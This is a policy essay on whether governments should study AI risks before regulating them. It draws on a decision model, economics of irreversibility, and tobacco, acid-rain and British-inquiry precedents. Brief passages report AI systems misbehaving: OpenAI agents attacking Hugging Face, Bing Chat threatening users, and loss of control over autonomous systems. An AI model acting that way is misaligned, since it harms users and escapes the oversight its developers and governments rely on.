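A panel that does not need government approval may still not be independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the UN panel has not made clear how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but some work for companies with a stake in the findings. One of them, Google DeepMind executive Joëlle Barral, said in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful"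 (*UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, The Straits Times).

Bengio, who has warned about AI risks for years, also argued for restraint at the same event, so her employer may not fully explain that remark. He wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that shouting about a danger invites others to shout back. Some cautious wording is accurate because the evidence is weak. A panel working by consensus also seems able to speak plainly when it has better evidence. In the September brief, its members wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

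### What a cautious report can settle

Defenders of cautious reports argue that people on both sides of a dispute can accept them and then debate what to do. If Republicans and Democrats have signed the same finding about how AI agents behave, a legislator who opposes a bill can no longer easily deny the problem and has to argue that the bill costs too much or would not work. A finding that scientists from China, Russia, the United States and Europe all accept is also harder to dismiss than Gladstone's plan, which an opponent could call the opinion of one contractor.

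This is a good argument for agreeing on the facts, but it works only if the agreed finding is specific enough to rule something out. Almost everyone accepts that advanced AI "presents risks", so a panel's agreement on that would settle nothing. The UN panel's finding that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems is more useful because it contradicts any company that claims to have them.

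Scientists also cannot accept a finding on behalf of their governments. On the day the UN panel published its brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. The brief probably did not persuade them to do so, since governments rarely negotiate a declaration in one day, but it gave them a common account of what had gone wrong. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, had voted against appointing the panel's members, so its government has little reason to feel bound by their findings.

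## The case for studying a risk before regulating it

A government that regulates AI before it understands a risk accepts the rule's drawbacks whether or not the danger turns out to be real. If experts could determine quickly and cheaply whether the danger was real, it would make sense to wait for them. Most people who want to study AI before regulating it make some version of this argument, but they disagree about what a government should do in the meantime.

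### Producing evidence or waiting for it

In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models test them and reduce their risks. That month, 17 researchers led from Stanford and Berkeley published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), a statement on how to write better laws. They wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, and warned that passing a major law without clearly understanding the risk may do more harm than good. For example, an American executive order and the EU's AI Act both used thresholds for training computing power to decide which models to cover, and the researchers knew of no solid evidence for those thresholds.

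They did not ask governments to wait, though. They wanted developers to disclose more about their models, and they wanted an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They also proposed that experts agree in advance on which policy should follow from each finding.

All 17 returned to the subject in the journal *Science* in July 2025, with three more colleagues. Lead author Rishi Bommasani explained in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), that policy can speed up the production of evidence, so that governments avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". Governments could encourage companies to have outsiders test models before release and to publish the results, and could protect independent researchers who test models in good faith. Bommasani acknowledged that people have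 used the demand for evidence to obstruct regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell raise the same concern in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Eight of the 20 scholars have also advised California's government directly, by helping to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

A duty to disclose is a modest safeguard, so a government that imposed one to gather evidence would already be regulating the risk while studying it.

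Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, started from similar premises. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. He pointed out that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with minimal effect on security threats. He also had not seen a meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 presidential election, as many people had feared. He added that respected experts shared his view of the evidence, probably referring to the scholars' statement.

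Casado's firm invests in technology companies that would have to pay to comply with new rules. This gives him a financial reason to set a high standard of proof, though it doesn't make him wrong. Fortune (2024) reported that he was a particularly forceful opponent of SB 1047 among venture capitalists.

He also didn't explain who should do the research or when it should be finished. Developers hold much of the evidence, and if they don't have to disclose it, others may never be able to meet his standard. The firm a16z would limit new laws to risks backed by evidence and objects to laws that focus only on how developers build models. The people who feared GPT-2 were wrong about it, but that is weak evidence about its successors. Unlike any search engine, OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face.

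### Rules that cost something first

One can also believe that AI is dangerous and still think it is too early for strict rules. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, accepted that there was strong evidence for the risks, but argued that rules for future technologies "frontload costs and delay benefits". Companies have to file reports and hire compliance staff straight away, and some potential competitors may give up. The benefit comes only when the danger does, and even then nobody sees it, because it is an accident that didn't happen. This makes such a law hard to defend at an election.

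Leicht also thought that advocates had lost credibility by warning early about AI-designed pathogens, and that this made officials less likely to believe later, better-founded warnings. He would have preferred them to concentrate on building expert bodies, such as the AI safety institutes, whose recommendations officials would take seriously once the risks became concrete.

He conceded that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents to warn people first. According to *Regulate AI now—or else?*, by spring 2026 he was arguing that regulation was inevitable and that further delay would make it worse. These positions are consistent, because waiting becomes less attractive as the harm gets closer.

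Winter and Bullock (2026) make the most ambitious version of this case in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now but spend almost any amount to be able to regulate well later. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. They support reporting duties, whistleblower protections and government testing, which they think would cost companies very little. They estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

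Winter and Bullock also give examples of legislation that technology overtook. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built one of the world's best models from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had signed the bill, California might have regulated the wrong models.

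### A model of the choice

A simple model shows when it is worthwhile to study a risk before regulating it. Suppose the risk is serious with probability *p*, and a serious risk causes a loss *L* if the government never regulates. A rule costs *C* and prevents any of the loss that has not yet occurred. A study costs *k*, and a fraction *d* of the loss occurs during the study. The values below are illustrative because nobody has measured them for AI.

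Let *p* = 0.2, *L* = 100, *C* = 10 and *k* = 0.1. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is *pL*, or 20. If it acts now, it loses *C*, or 10, whether or not the risk is serious.

A perfect study always finds the right answer. Four times out of five, it shows that the risk is not serious, and the government pays only for the study. Otherwise the government also pays for the rule, after suffering part of the loss. The expected cost of studying first is therefore:

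*p*(*dL* + *C*) + *k*

If a tenth of the loss occurs during the study, this comes to 0.2 × (10 + 10) + 0.1 = 4.1, less than half the cost of acting now. If half of the loss occurs, it comes to 12.1, and the government should act now. The two choices cost the same at *d* = 0.395, so studying first is the better choice if less than about two-fifths of the loss can occur during the study.

The value of information is how much learning something improves the expected outcome of a decision. A free, instant and perfect study would reduce the expected cost from 10 to 2, because the government would adopt the rule only in the one case in five that needs it. The information is therefore worth 8. At *d* = 0.1, the harm during the study offsets 2 of the 8. At *d* = 0.5 it offsets 10, more than the information is worth. The study's budget matters much less than its speed. Even with fifty times the budget,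 a quick study would still have a slightly lower expected cost than acting now.

So far the model understates the case for studying first, because it assumes that a rule written today works as well as one written after a study. The home-taping law suggests otherwise. Suppose that a hasty rule has only an even chance of preventing the loss, while a study would also identify a rule that works. Acting now would then cost 10 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 20, the same as doing nothing and more than even the slow study, at 12.1. The hasty rule would have to work about nine times in ten to beat the slow study. This is probably the best argument for studying first, and it applies even to people who are sure that the danger is real. It is weaker where a legislature can quickly repair a rule that fails.

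### When the government ignores the warning

The model also assumes that the government always acts on a true warning. Let it act only with probability *s*, and assume that the study never raises a false alarm. The expected cost becomes:

*p*[*s*(*dL* + *C*) + (1 − *s*)*L*] + *k*

If the government acts on only half of the true warnings, the quick study's cost rises from 4.1 to 12.1, which makes it a worse choice than an immediate rule even though it is fast and perfectly accurate. The two options break even when *s*, the share of true warnings the government acts on, is about 0.63. A slower study requires a higher share, at least 0.84 if 30% of the loss occurs during the study.

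This probability differs from the share of recommendations a government adopts, because a legislature could adopt nine of a panel's ten recommendations and ignore the one that would have prevented the loss. Casado and the scholars say little about *s*, though a government's record of acting on advice should affect how much a study is worth.

A government can also add an interim measure during the review, such as requiring outside engineers to check the environments in which companies test their agents. Suppose the measure costs 1 and reduces the share of the loss that occurs during a slow study from 0.5 to 0.1. The total cost is then 5.1, compared with 12.1 for the slow study alone and 10 for the permanent rule. Even if the measure cost almost 6, the total would still be lower than for the permanent rule. But if the measure lapses when the study ends, and the government then acts on only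 half of the true warnings, the total rises to 13.1.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never regulate | 20 |
| Regulate now with a rule that works | 10 |
| Regulate now with a rule that works half the time | 20 |
| Study first; a tenth of the loss occurs meanwhile | 4.1 |
| Study first; half of the loss occurs meanwhile | 12.1 |
| Study first; a tenth of the loss occurs meanwhile, and the government acts on half of true warnings | 12.1 |
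| Slow study with an interim measure | 5.1 |

### Choices that are hard to undo

Economists have studied the value of waiting since the 1970s, mostly for decisions about the environment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied how to choose between preserving land and developing it when the value of preservation is uncertain. A planner who preserves a valley can still build a dam there after learning that the valley is worth little, but can't restore the valley once the dam is built. This gives the planner a reason to preserve the valley beyond the expected benefits of preservation.

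Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year. The OECD credits all three economists with the idea of quasi-option value, which is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only if the decision is uncertain and irreversible and there is a chance to learn more, so waiting for a study that can't reduce the uncertainty gains nothing. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that, for all-or-nothing choices, quasi-option value cannot exceed the value of the information itself.

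Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument, depending on which choice they think is irreversible. Casado might say that a company can't recover the money it spends complying with an unnecessary rule. Someone who fears AI might reply that a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) combines two kinds of irreversibility in one model. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, so there is also a reason to act early.

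In Pindyck's simplest version, a government has to choose when to end emissions of a pollutant permanently, while the damage from each unit rises or falls unpredictably. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act as soon as the expected damage equals the cost of the policy. Pindyck found that it should wait until the damage reaches γ/(γ − 1) times that level, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4%, no expected trend in the damage and annual volatility of 20%, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the damage is twice the ordinary threshold.

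This result supports waiting, but it depends on the pollutant building up gradually, so that an extra year of delay adds only one more year's emissions. The economist Charles Sims notes that the irreversible costs of a policy often matter more than irreversible damage, but he reexamined the question for cases with a tipping point. Loss of control over AI systems, which Bengio and colleagues define as having no clear way to regain control, looks more like a tipping point than a gradual buildup.

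### Learning while a technology spreads

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applied this reasoning to a technology that, like AI, could spread through the whole economy and make it grow faster. In the paper's model, the technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have already adopted it may then be unable to give it up. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. For example, if people start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would take ten years on average to cause a disaster, then ten years without one should lower their estimate to about 8%.

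An industry should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman found that society should therefore adopt it gradually, beginning with the industries where it could do the least damage, and speed up only once a disaster looks very unlikely. They also found that if the potential damage is large, society should generally adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong and a short delay loses only a small share of very large long-run gains.

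Like Casado, Acemoglu and Lensman want society to learn before it commits itself, but their model supports delaying the technology rather than regulation. In the model, companies left alone adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Banning it from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen may therefore help. Anyone who cites their work as a reason to postpone regulation has to explain why companies should keep deploying AI in the meantime.

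One possible explanation is that people learn about AI by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed, mostly for simplicity, that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's 1974 article had made a similar assumption about developing land. The assumption is only partly true of AI. Before releasing a model, laboratories can test whether it helps to design weapons, but they can't easily observe how millions of people will misuse it. Keeping a model in the laboratory could therefore slow the learning that was supposed to justify the wait. This is a much stronger argument for releasing the model to a limited number of users and watching closely than for releasing it to everyone at once.

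### Whether governments can reverse a rule

A government that regulates first and studies the risk afterwards may find an unnecessary rule hard to repeal. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre in Utah, raises this concern in *Regulatory real options*, its comments on draft US guidance for assessing regulations. The comments cite an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that agencies have never updated 67.4% of federal regulations. They also cite the USA Patriot Act, which was due to expire in 2005 but which Congress extended several times.

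The Deloitte figure shows that agencies rarely revise their rules, but it doesn't show that they can't, and some of those rules may be working well. The draft guidance itself warned that delay may be especially harmful when a rule protects people from irreversible harm. Still, companies build products around a rule and officials build careers on enforcing it, so repealing it is probably harder than people expect when the rule is new.

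Suppose, in the model, that the government regulates at once, studies the risk at the same time, and repeals the rule if the risk proves not to be serious. If repeal saves half of the rule's cost, the expected cost is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 = 6.1. That is more than the 4.1 for a quick study without a rule, but about half the cost of a slow study without one. If repeal saves nothing, the expected cost is 10.1, and the money spent on the study is wasted. People who worry that rules are permanent therefore have a good reason to want expiry dates, if legislators are willing to let rules expire, but a weaker reason to want no rule at all, especially when a study will take a long time.

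### When nobody knows the probability or the loss

Nobody knows *p* or *L* for the worst AI risks, but the choice often doesn't depend on their exact values. If the other numbers stay the same and a tenth of the loss occurs during the study, studying first is the cheapest choice for any *p* between about 0.1% and 49.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% should both want the study. If half of the loss occurs during the study, the range shrinks to between 0.25% and 16.5%, and the person who puts the risk at 40% should want the rule now. People who seem to disagree about how likely a disaster is may actually disagree about how much time is left.

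The size of the loss causes more trouble. If *L* is 1,000 instead of 100 and *p* is still 0.2, studying first pays only if less than about 4% of the loss can occur while the study runs. Some scholars treat human extinction as an infinite loss, which would justify almost any precaution. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits of AI could be just as large, because it might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the total risk if authoritarian states kept developing AI. If they are right, *C* could be enormous as well, and nobody can use the model to make a decision until both *L* and *C* have limits. Winter and Bullock fall back on the argument that new technologies have usually benefited society. This is reasonable for most inventions, but it is weak evidence about an invention that people fear because it is unlike the others.

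The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favours strong AI regulation, argues that a disaster can be foreseeable even if it has never happened before. Geologists expected Mount St Helens to erupt, for instance, although it had been quiet for more than a century. The comparison is limited because geologists had seen many other volcanoes erupt, while nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe. The group is more convincing when it replies to people who say the government knows too little to write safety rules. It says the government should start collecting the information it lacks by requiring developers to report serious incidents and their cybersecurity spending. This would cost much less than a licensing system and would help narrow the range of plausible values for *p*. Casado's argument for waiting gives him little reason to oppose it.

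## The case that reviews postpone action

The computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also want governments to have better evidence about AI, but they think a government that simply waits for it may not get it. Their paper *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, because companies and researchers produce much more evidence about some dangers than about others. It adds that industries have often tried to delay regulation by calling for more research.

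### Why the evidence is skewed

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from its mistakes. Before 2020, developers usually released the code and methods behind their best systems, but they have since become much more selective.

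Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile remarks about an ethnic group, and check that it has stopped. It is harder to find out whether the model still describes members of that group in subtly different terms. Even safety tests may measure something other than safety. Casper and colleagues cite a study of harmlessness tests, which found that many of them mostly reflected a model's general capability.

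A harm that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think these successes made safety warnings easier to neglect. Some engineers warned against the launch, but their managers overruled them.

The last source of bias is the people who do the research. An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they mainly emphasised system performance and seldom mentioned users' rights or ethical principles. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 scholars who called for evidence-based policy in 2024 had business interests that their statement didn't disclose. Most of the five had co-founded technology companies that regulation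 might affect. The scholars later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations.

If all this is right, a government that acts only on well-documented risks will tend to miss the ones that companies conceal, that are hard to measure or that have no precedent. The argument is strongest for concealed risks, because companies have an obvious reason to hide harms and the public record probably understates them. It is weaker for unprecedented harms, because a lack of data about a disaster could mean that it is very unlikely or only that it hasn't happened yet. Researchers who worry about AI also choose what to study, and they may exaggerate some dangers. The skew in the evidence is therefore a good reason not to feel reassured by a lack of proof, but a government can't use it to work out how large the missing risks are.

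### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

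They propose 15 goals for regulation. Developers would have to register their most capable systems with the government, report on the risks, commission an independent assessment, document any procedures for shutting a system down and promptly report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

These would have to be legal duties because companies otherwise have a reason not to write down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, an opposing lawyer could later show the email to a jury. Without a duty to keep records, a company that never looks for dangers may be safer in court than one that does. If every developer has to keep records, a company that keeps poor ones will compare badly with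 the others.

One objection is that these duties would be too burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to some of the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. Another objection is that the documents would lead to stricter regulation or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that it was necessary, which is the point of evidence-based policy. This is a good answer to companies that fear new laws, but it is less reassuring to those that fear lawsuits, because a plaintiff can use a document without persuading any legislator.

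The table shows how many of the 15 goals each jurisdiction met in February 2025, according to Casper and colleagues. The count includes measures that governments had only proposed: all six of Brazil's, both of the partial ones in the United States and one of the partial ones in China.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
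| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The only goal that the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom each met was having a government institute that studies AI. They had appointed people to assess the risks but had not enacted any of the proposed duties that would make developers supply the evidence. A review is most likely to cause delay in this situation, because the reviewers can keep reporting that they know too little. However, the scores are nearly two years old, and much of the EU's law had not yet taken effect when Casper and colleagues counted it.

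### Tobacco companies and the surgeon general

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess who made several similar statements about regulation. One came from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another came from members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and complained of its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but people who honestly believe the evidence is weak would say much the same thing.

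The tobacco companies' motives are better documented. In 1950 researchers published the first solid evidence of the health risks of smoking, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*. In 1954 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies and a public relations executive, John W. Hill, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced the companies to fund science instead of shunning it, and to use it to sow doubt. The companies could then say that scientists were still investigating the question, and they had no reason to want the investigation to end.

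The government's own review began with people who wanted action. On 1 June 1961 the presidents of four health organisations, including the American Cancer Society, asked President Kennedy for a commission on tobacco. Terry (1983), the surgeon general at the time, recalled meeting representatives of the four groups in January 1962 and then formally proposing an advisory committee.

The health groups asked for a solution that would "interfere least with the freedom of industry", according to AJMC's *Surgeon General's Smoking and Health Turns 50*. Donald Shopland, who later edited many of the surgeon general's reports, told the Cancer History Project that two tobacco industry representatives also helped to draw up the original criteria for the study. A sceptic in 1962 could reasonably have expected a long and inconclusive review.

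The committee reported two years after Terry's proposal. It worked quickly partly because its ten members, helped by more than 150 consultants, reviewed over 7,000 published articles rather than waiting for new experiments. On 11 January 1964 they concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men and probably in women, according to CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*. They also found that the death rate was 70% higher among smokers than among non-smokers. Terry released the report on a Saturday to limit its effect on the stock market and get the most coverage in the Sunday papers, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*.

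In July 1965 Congress passed a law that required a health warning on every packet of cigarettes from the start of 1966. The law was weak, and also prevented the Federal Trade Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969. Even so, it came only 18 months after the report, and more than 15 years after the first solid evidence.

The industry's campaign against that evidence probably caused much more of this delay than the government's review did. The review took about two and a half years from the health groups' letter, and there is little sign that Congress would have passed a law in that time without the review. The committee more likely sped up the law, because it officially answered a question that the companies wanted to keep open. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign, later wrote that "a demand for scientific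 proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues quote this approvingly, but the claim is too general, because the surgeon general's committee also demanded scientific proof and found it.

Tobacco companies later learned to influence official reviews as well. The US Food and Drug Administration commissioned the Institute of Medicine, a body of expert advisers, to report on the science of reducing the harm from tobacco. Philip Morris urged the institute's committee to hear from everyone with a stake in the subject. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* draws on documents that tobacco companies had to release in lawsuits. It describes how the companies delivered carefully prepared messages to the committee and were satisfied with its report. AI panels face the same problem because they also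 depend on the companies they study.

### Ten years of research on acid rain

In the 1970s, scientists in North America found that pollution from power plants, factories and vehicles was making rain more acidic and damaging lakes. In June 1980 Congress ordered a ten-year study, which became the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program. That August the Carter administration agreed to negotiate a treaty with Canada to reduce the pollution. The government thus intended to study the problem and act on it at the same time.

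The acid rain treaty talks between the United States and Canada broke down in 1982, after Ronald Reagan became president. Some of the scientific disagreement was genuine. Riordan, an Environmental Protection Agency official who took part in the talks, says in *Acid Deposition* that scientists from both countries agreed that acid rain had damaged several hundred lakes. The Canadians wanted to use those lakes to estimate the damage across the whole region. The Americans refused, because researchers had mostly studied places with known problems, and soils elsewhere might protect the water better.

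In the same year, members of Congress from the north-eastern states tried to pass a law to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. Reagan and members from Midwestern states with high-sulphur coal opposed it. They said the controls would probably cost as much as $4 billion a year, and they wanted more research before deciding.

Supporters of the controls could not pass their bill, so they tried to keep the research from becoming an excuse for delay. They agreed to support the research only if their opponents explained why each gap in knowledge mattered to the decision, the researchers showed that they could substantially reduce the uncertainty within five to ten years, and Congress provided the money. Everyone who accepted these terms assumed that little further damage would occur in the meantime. In the simple decision model, studying a risk first is worthwhile under the same condition.

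The federal research programme on acid rain was well funded, but its reports were late. *Acid Rain* (1987), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put annual spending at about $17 million in 1982 and $85 million in 1987. The programme had promised its first overall assessment for 1985 and still had not published it. A new research director was rewriting the document, and many agencies had to approve it. The annual reports were also six to thirteen months late. In the law that created the programme, Congress had asked it to recommend action, but none of the annual reports recommended a policy, because officials thought too much was still uncertain.

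The assessment finally appeared in September 1987, and its summary played down the problem. Riordan noted that the summary differed in substance and tone from the scientific chapters. Schindler, a Canadian ecologist, was much harsher in *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* (1992). He pointed out that the summary counted lakes as damaged only if their pH was below 5, although studies in several countries had found biological damage below 6. A lake with a pH of 5 is ten times as acidic as one with a pH of 6. Schindler's team had experimentally acidified a lake to a pH of 5.05. Their work indicated that this much acid would eliminate about a third of the lake's species, but the lake was undamaged by the summary's standard.

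Schindler also wrote that officials used the slogan "not enough is known" to justify both spending lavishly on science and delaying controls. He was not a neutral observer, since the programme had ignored some of his results and refused to fund a project at his research station. But he acknowledged that the programme improved after its director resigned and a representative withdrew the summary at a congressional hearing. Its final report ran to more than 6,000 pages and found that acid rain had acidified 47% of the acidic lakes in the eastern United States. The report also contained findings that opponents of controls could cite. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) reported that only 4% of the sampled lakes were acidic and that there was no evidence of harm to crops.

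By then Congress was already moving towards a law. George H. W. Bush had promised during the 1988 election campaign to be "the environmental president", and an environmental group persuaded his chief counsel to support a market in pollution permits, according to the National Academies. In early 1990 Kulp, the research director who had resigned, wrote in *Acid Rain* that there was wide support for further controls and that Congress was debating several bills to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about half. Congress passed one that year. Milton Russell of the University of Tennessee judged that the research had virtually no influence on it. In *NAPAP*, he blamed the programme for failing to explain its findings in time, but also politicians who wanted a law more than a full discussion of the science.

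Political opposition was the main cause of the delay. Reagan opposed new controls throughout his presidency, so Congress would probably have needed enough votes to override a veto. But the research programme made that opposition easier to defend, because opponents of controls could say that they were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the problem and would have an answer by 1990. Without the programme, they would have had to argue more openly that clean lakes weren't worth the cost. It's hard to say how many votes this would have changed. The law advanced quickly once a president supported it, which suggests that missing knowledge had not been the real obstacle. Riordan similarly suggested that people demand less scientific certainty when they already agree about what to do.

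The opponents had also overestimated the cost of controls, or at least of well-designed ones. The programme created by the 1990 law exceeded its goals at a fraction of the predicted price, according to The White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*. The delay was arguably worthwhile, because a law passed in 1982 might not have included the permit market. That is a fair argument for waiting, but not for the study, since the idea for the market came from an environmental group rather than the government's researchers.

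### Whether attention fades after an inquiry

In Britain, the suspicion that governments appoint inquiries so that attention will fade is called the long-grass argument. The name comes from the expression for kicking a ball into long grass, where nobody will find it.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested the argument in 2007 by following press coverage of 40 British disasters, scandals and other controversies between 1984 and 2003. The government appointed a public inquiry into 18 of them, including the Hillsborough football disaster and the Dunblane school shooting. It did not appoint one for the other 22, which included the Lockerbie bombing and the Potters Bar rail crash, although newspapers had reported calls for an inquiry in each case.

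Sulitzeanu-Kenan counted broadsheet articles about each event over eight weeks, in four equal periods, leaving out those that mentioned it only in passing, such as match reports that referred to Hillsborough. Comparing coverage before and after each appointment would have been simpler, but ministers announced eight of the 18 inquiries within a day of the event, too soon for such a comparison. If the long-grass argument were true, coverage should have fallen faster for the events with an inquiry.

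Coverage fell quickly in both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.229). If inquiries had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan also found a likely reason why so many people believe the long-grass argument. Governments tend to appoint inquiries into the events that get the most coverage, and coverage of those events also falls fastest in the first few weeks because it starts higher. The correlation between the initial coverage and the initial fall was 0.92. An early version of the analysis seemed to show that inquiries made attention fade faster, but the effect disappeared when Sulitzeanu-Kenan chose a comparison group with more initial coverage. A big story that leaves the front pages after a minister appoints an inquiry might have done so anyway.

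With only 40 events, the test could have missed a moderate effect. But the two groups differed in a way that should have biased the test toward the long-grass argument. The events with an inquiry began with about 56 articles per newspaper per week, compared with 36 for the others, so their coverage would probably have fallen faster even if the inquiries did nothing.

### Whether an inquiry protects the minister

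Sulitzeanu-Kenan ran the online experiments for *If they get it right* in July 2004 to test whether an inquiry protects the minister who appoints it. About half the participants read a newspaper-style story about a fictional arthritis drug that the health department had approved and then withdrawn. Some of them also read that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate. Everyone who read the story then rated how responsible the minister was and whether the minister should resign.

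The appointment made no significant difference to these ratings (*p* = 0.95). On a ten-point scale, participants held the drug-safety agency most responsible, with an average rating of 8.05, followed by the department at 7.11 and the minister at 6.05. The agency's role in the failure therefore protected the minister from some of the blame, but the inquiry did not.

The other participants read the same story followed by a verdict that either cleared or criticised the department. Some read that the verdict came from a judge's inquiry, others that it came from a politician. The table shows how credible they found each one on a ten-point scale.

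| Source of the verdict | Cleared the department | Criticised the department |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |
| Politician's speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |

People found the judge much more credible than a politician only when the judge criticised the government. Even then, the judge's report did not have significantly more influence over whom people blamed. Sulitzeanu-Kenan compares this with the Hutton inquiry into the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert. Commentators praised Lord Hutton's independence while he was taking evidence in 2003, then ridiculed him when his report largely cleared the government.

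The participants were not a representative sample of the British public, though Sulitzeanu-Kenan adjusted the results for sex and voting intention. They also read only one story, in which they found the critical verdict more accurate than the favourable one. People might more readily believe a favourable report about a less obvious failure. Still, the results suggest that a government cannot rely on an official panel to reassure people who already think AI is dangerous.

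Neither study shows that reviews are harmless. Both dealt with inquiries into past events, so they apply only partly to AI reviews. The 2007 study also tracked coverage for only eight weeks, less than half the 120 days that the White House gave its task force. More importantly, newspapers can keep covering a problem while legislators do nothing about it. Acid rain was still one of the most controversial environmental issues in the United States in 1987, when GAO noted that members of Congress introduced several bills on it every year. None became law until 1990. A review can therefore help postpone a law even if nobody loses interest, by giving legislators who oppose it a respectable reason to vote against it. To find out whether AI reviews have this effect, researchers would have to track bills instead of counting newspaper articles.

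## The case that reviews prepare the ground for law

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, examines what governments did after commissions reported. He argues that commissions often lead to reforms that would not otherwise have happened, even when a president appointed them mainly to escape criticism. People who take this view of AI reviews accept that a report changes nothing by itself, but they expect legislators to need one once an accident or scandal has made them willing to act.

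### How a report becomes a law

American legislators struggle to agree on major reforms. Most important bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, officials defend their agencies' powers, and members of each party distrust proposals from the other. After a disaster, nearly all of them may want change but disagree about what to change. Tama thinks a commission can give them a focal point, an option that people choose partly because they expect others to choose it. If prominent Republicans and Democrats have signed a proposal, a legislator can assume it is reasonably sound and politically safe to support. The Congressional Research Service also lists political acceptability among the possible advantages of commissions.

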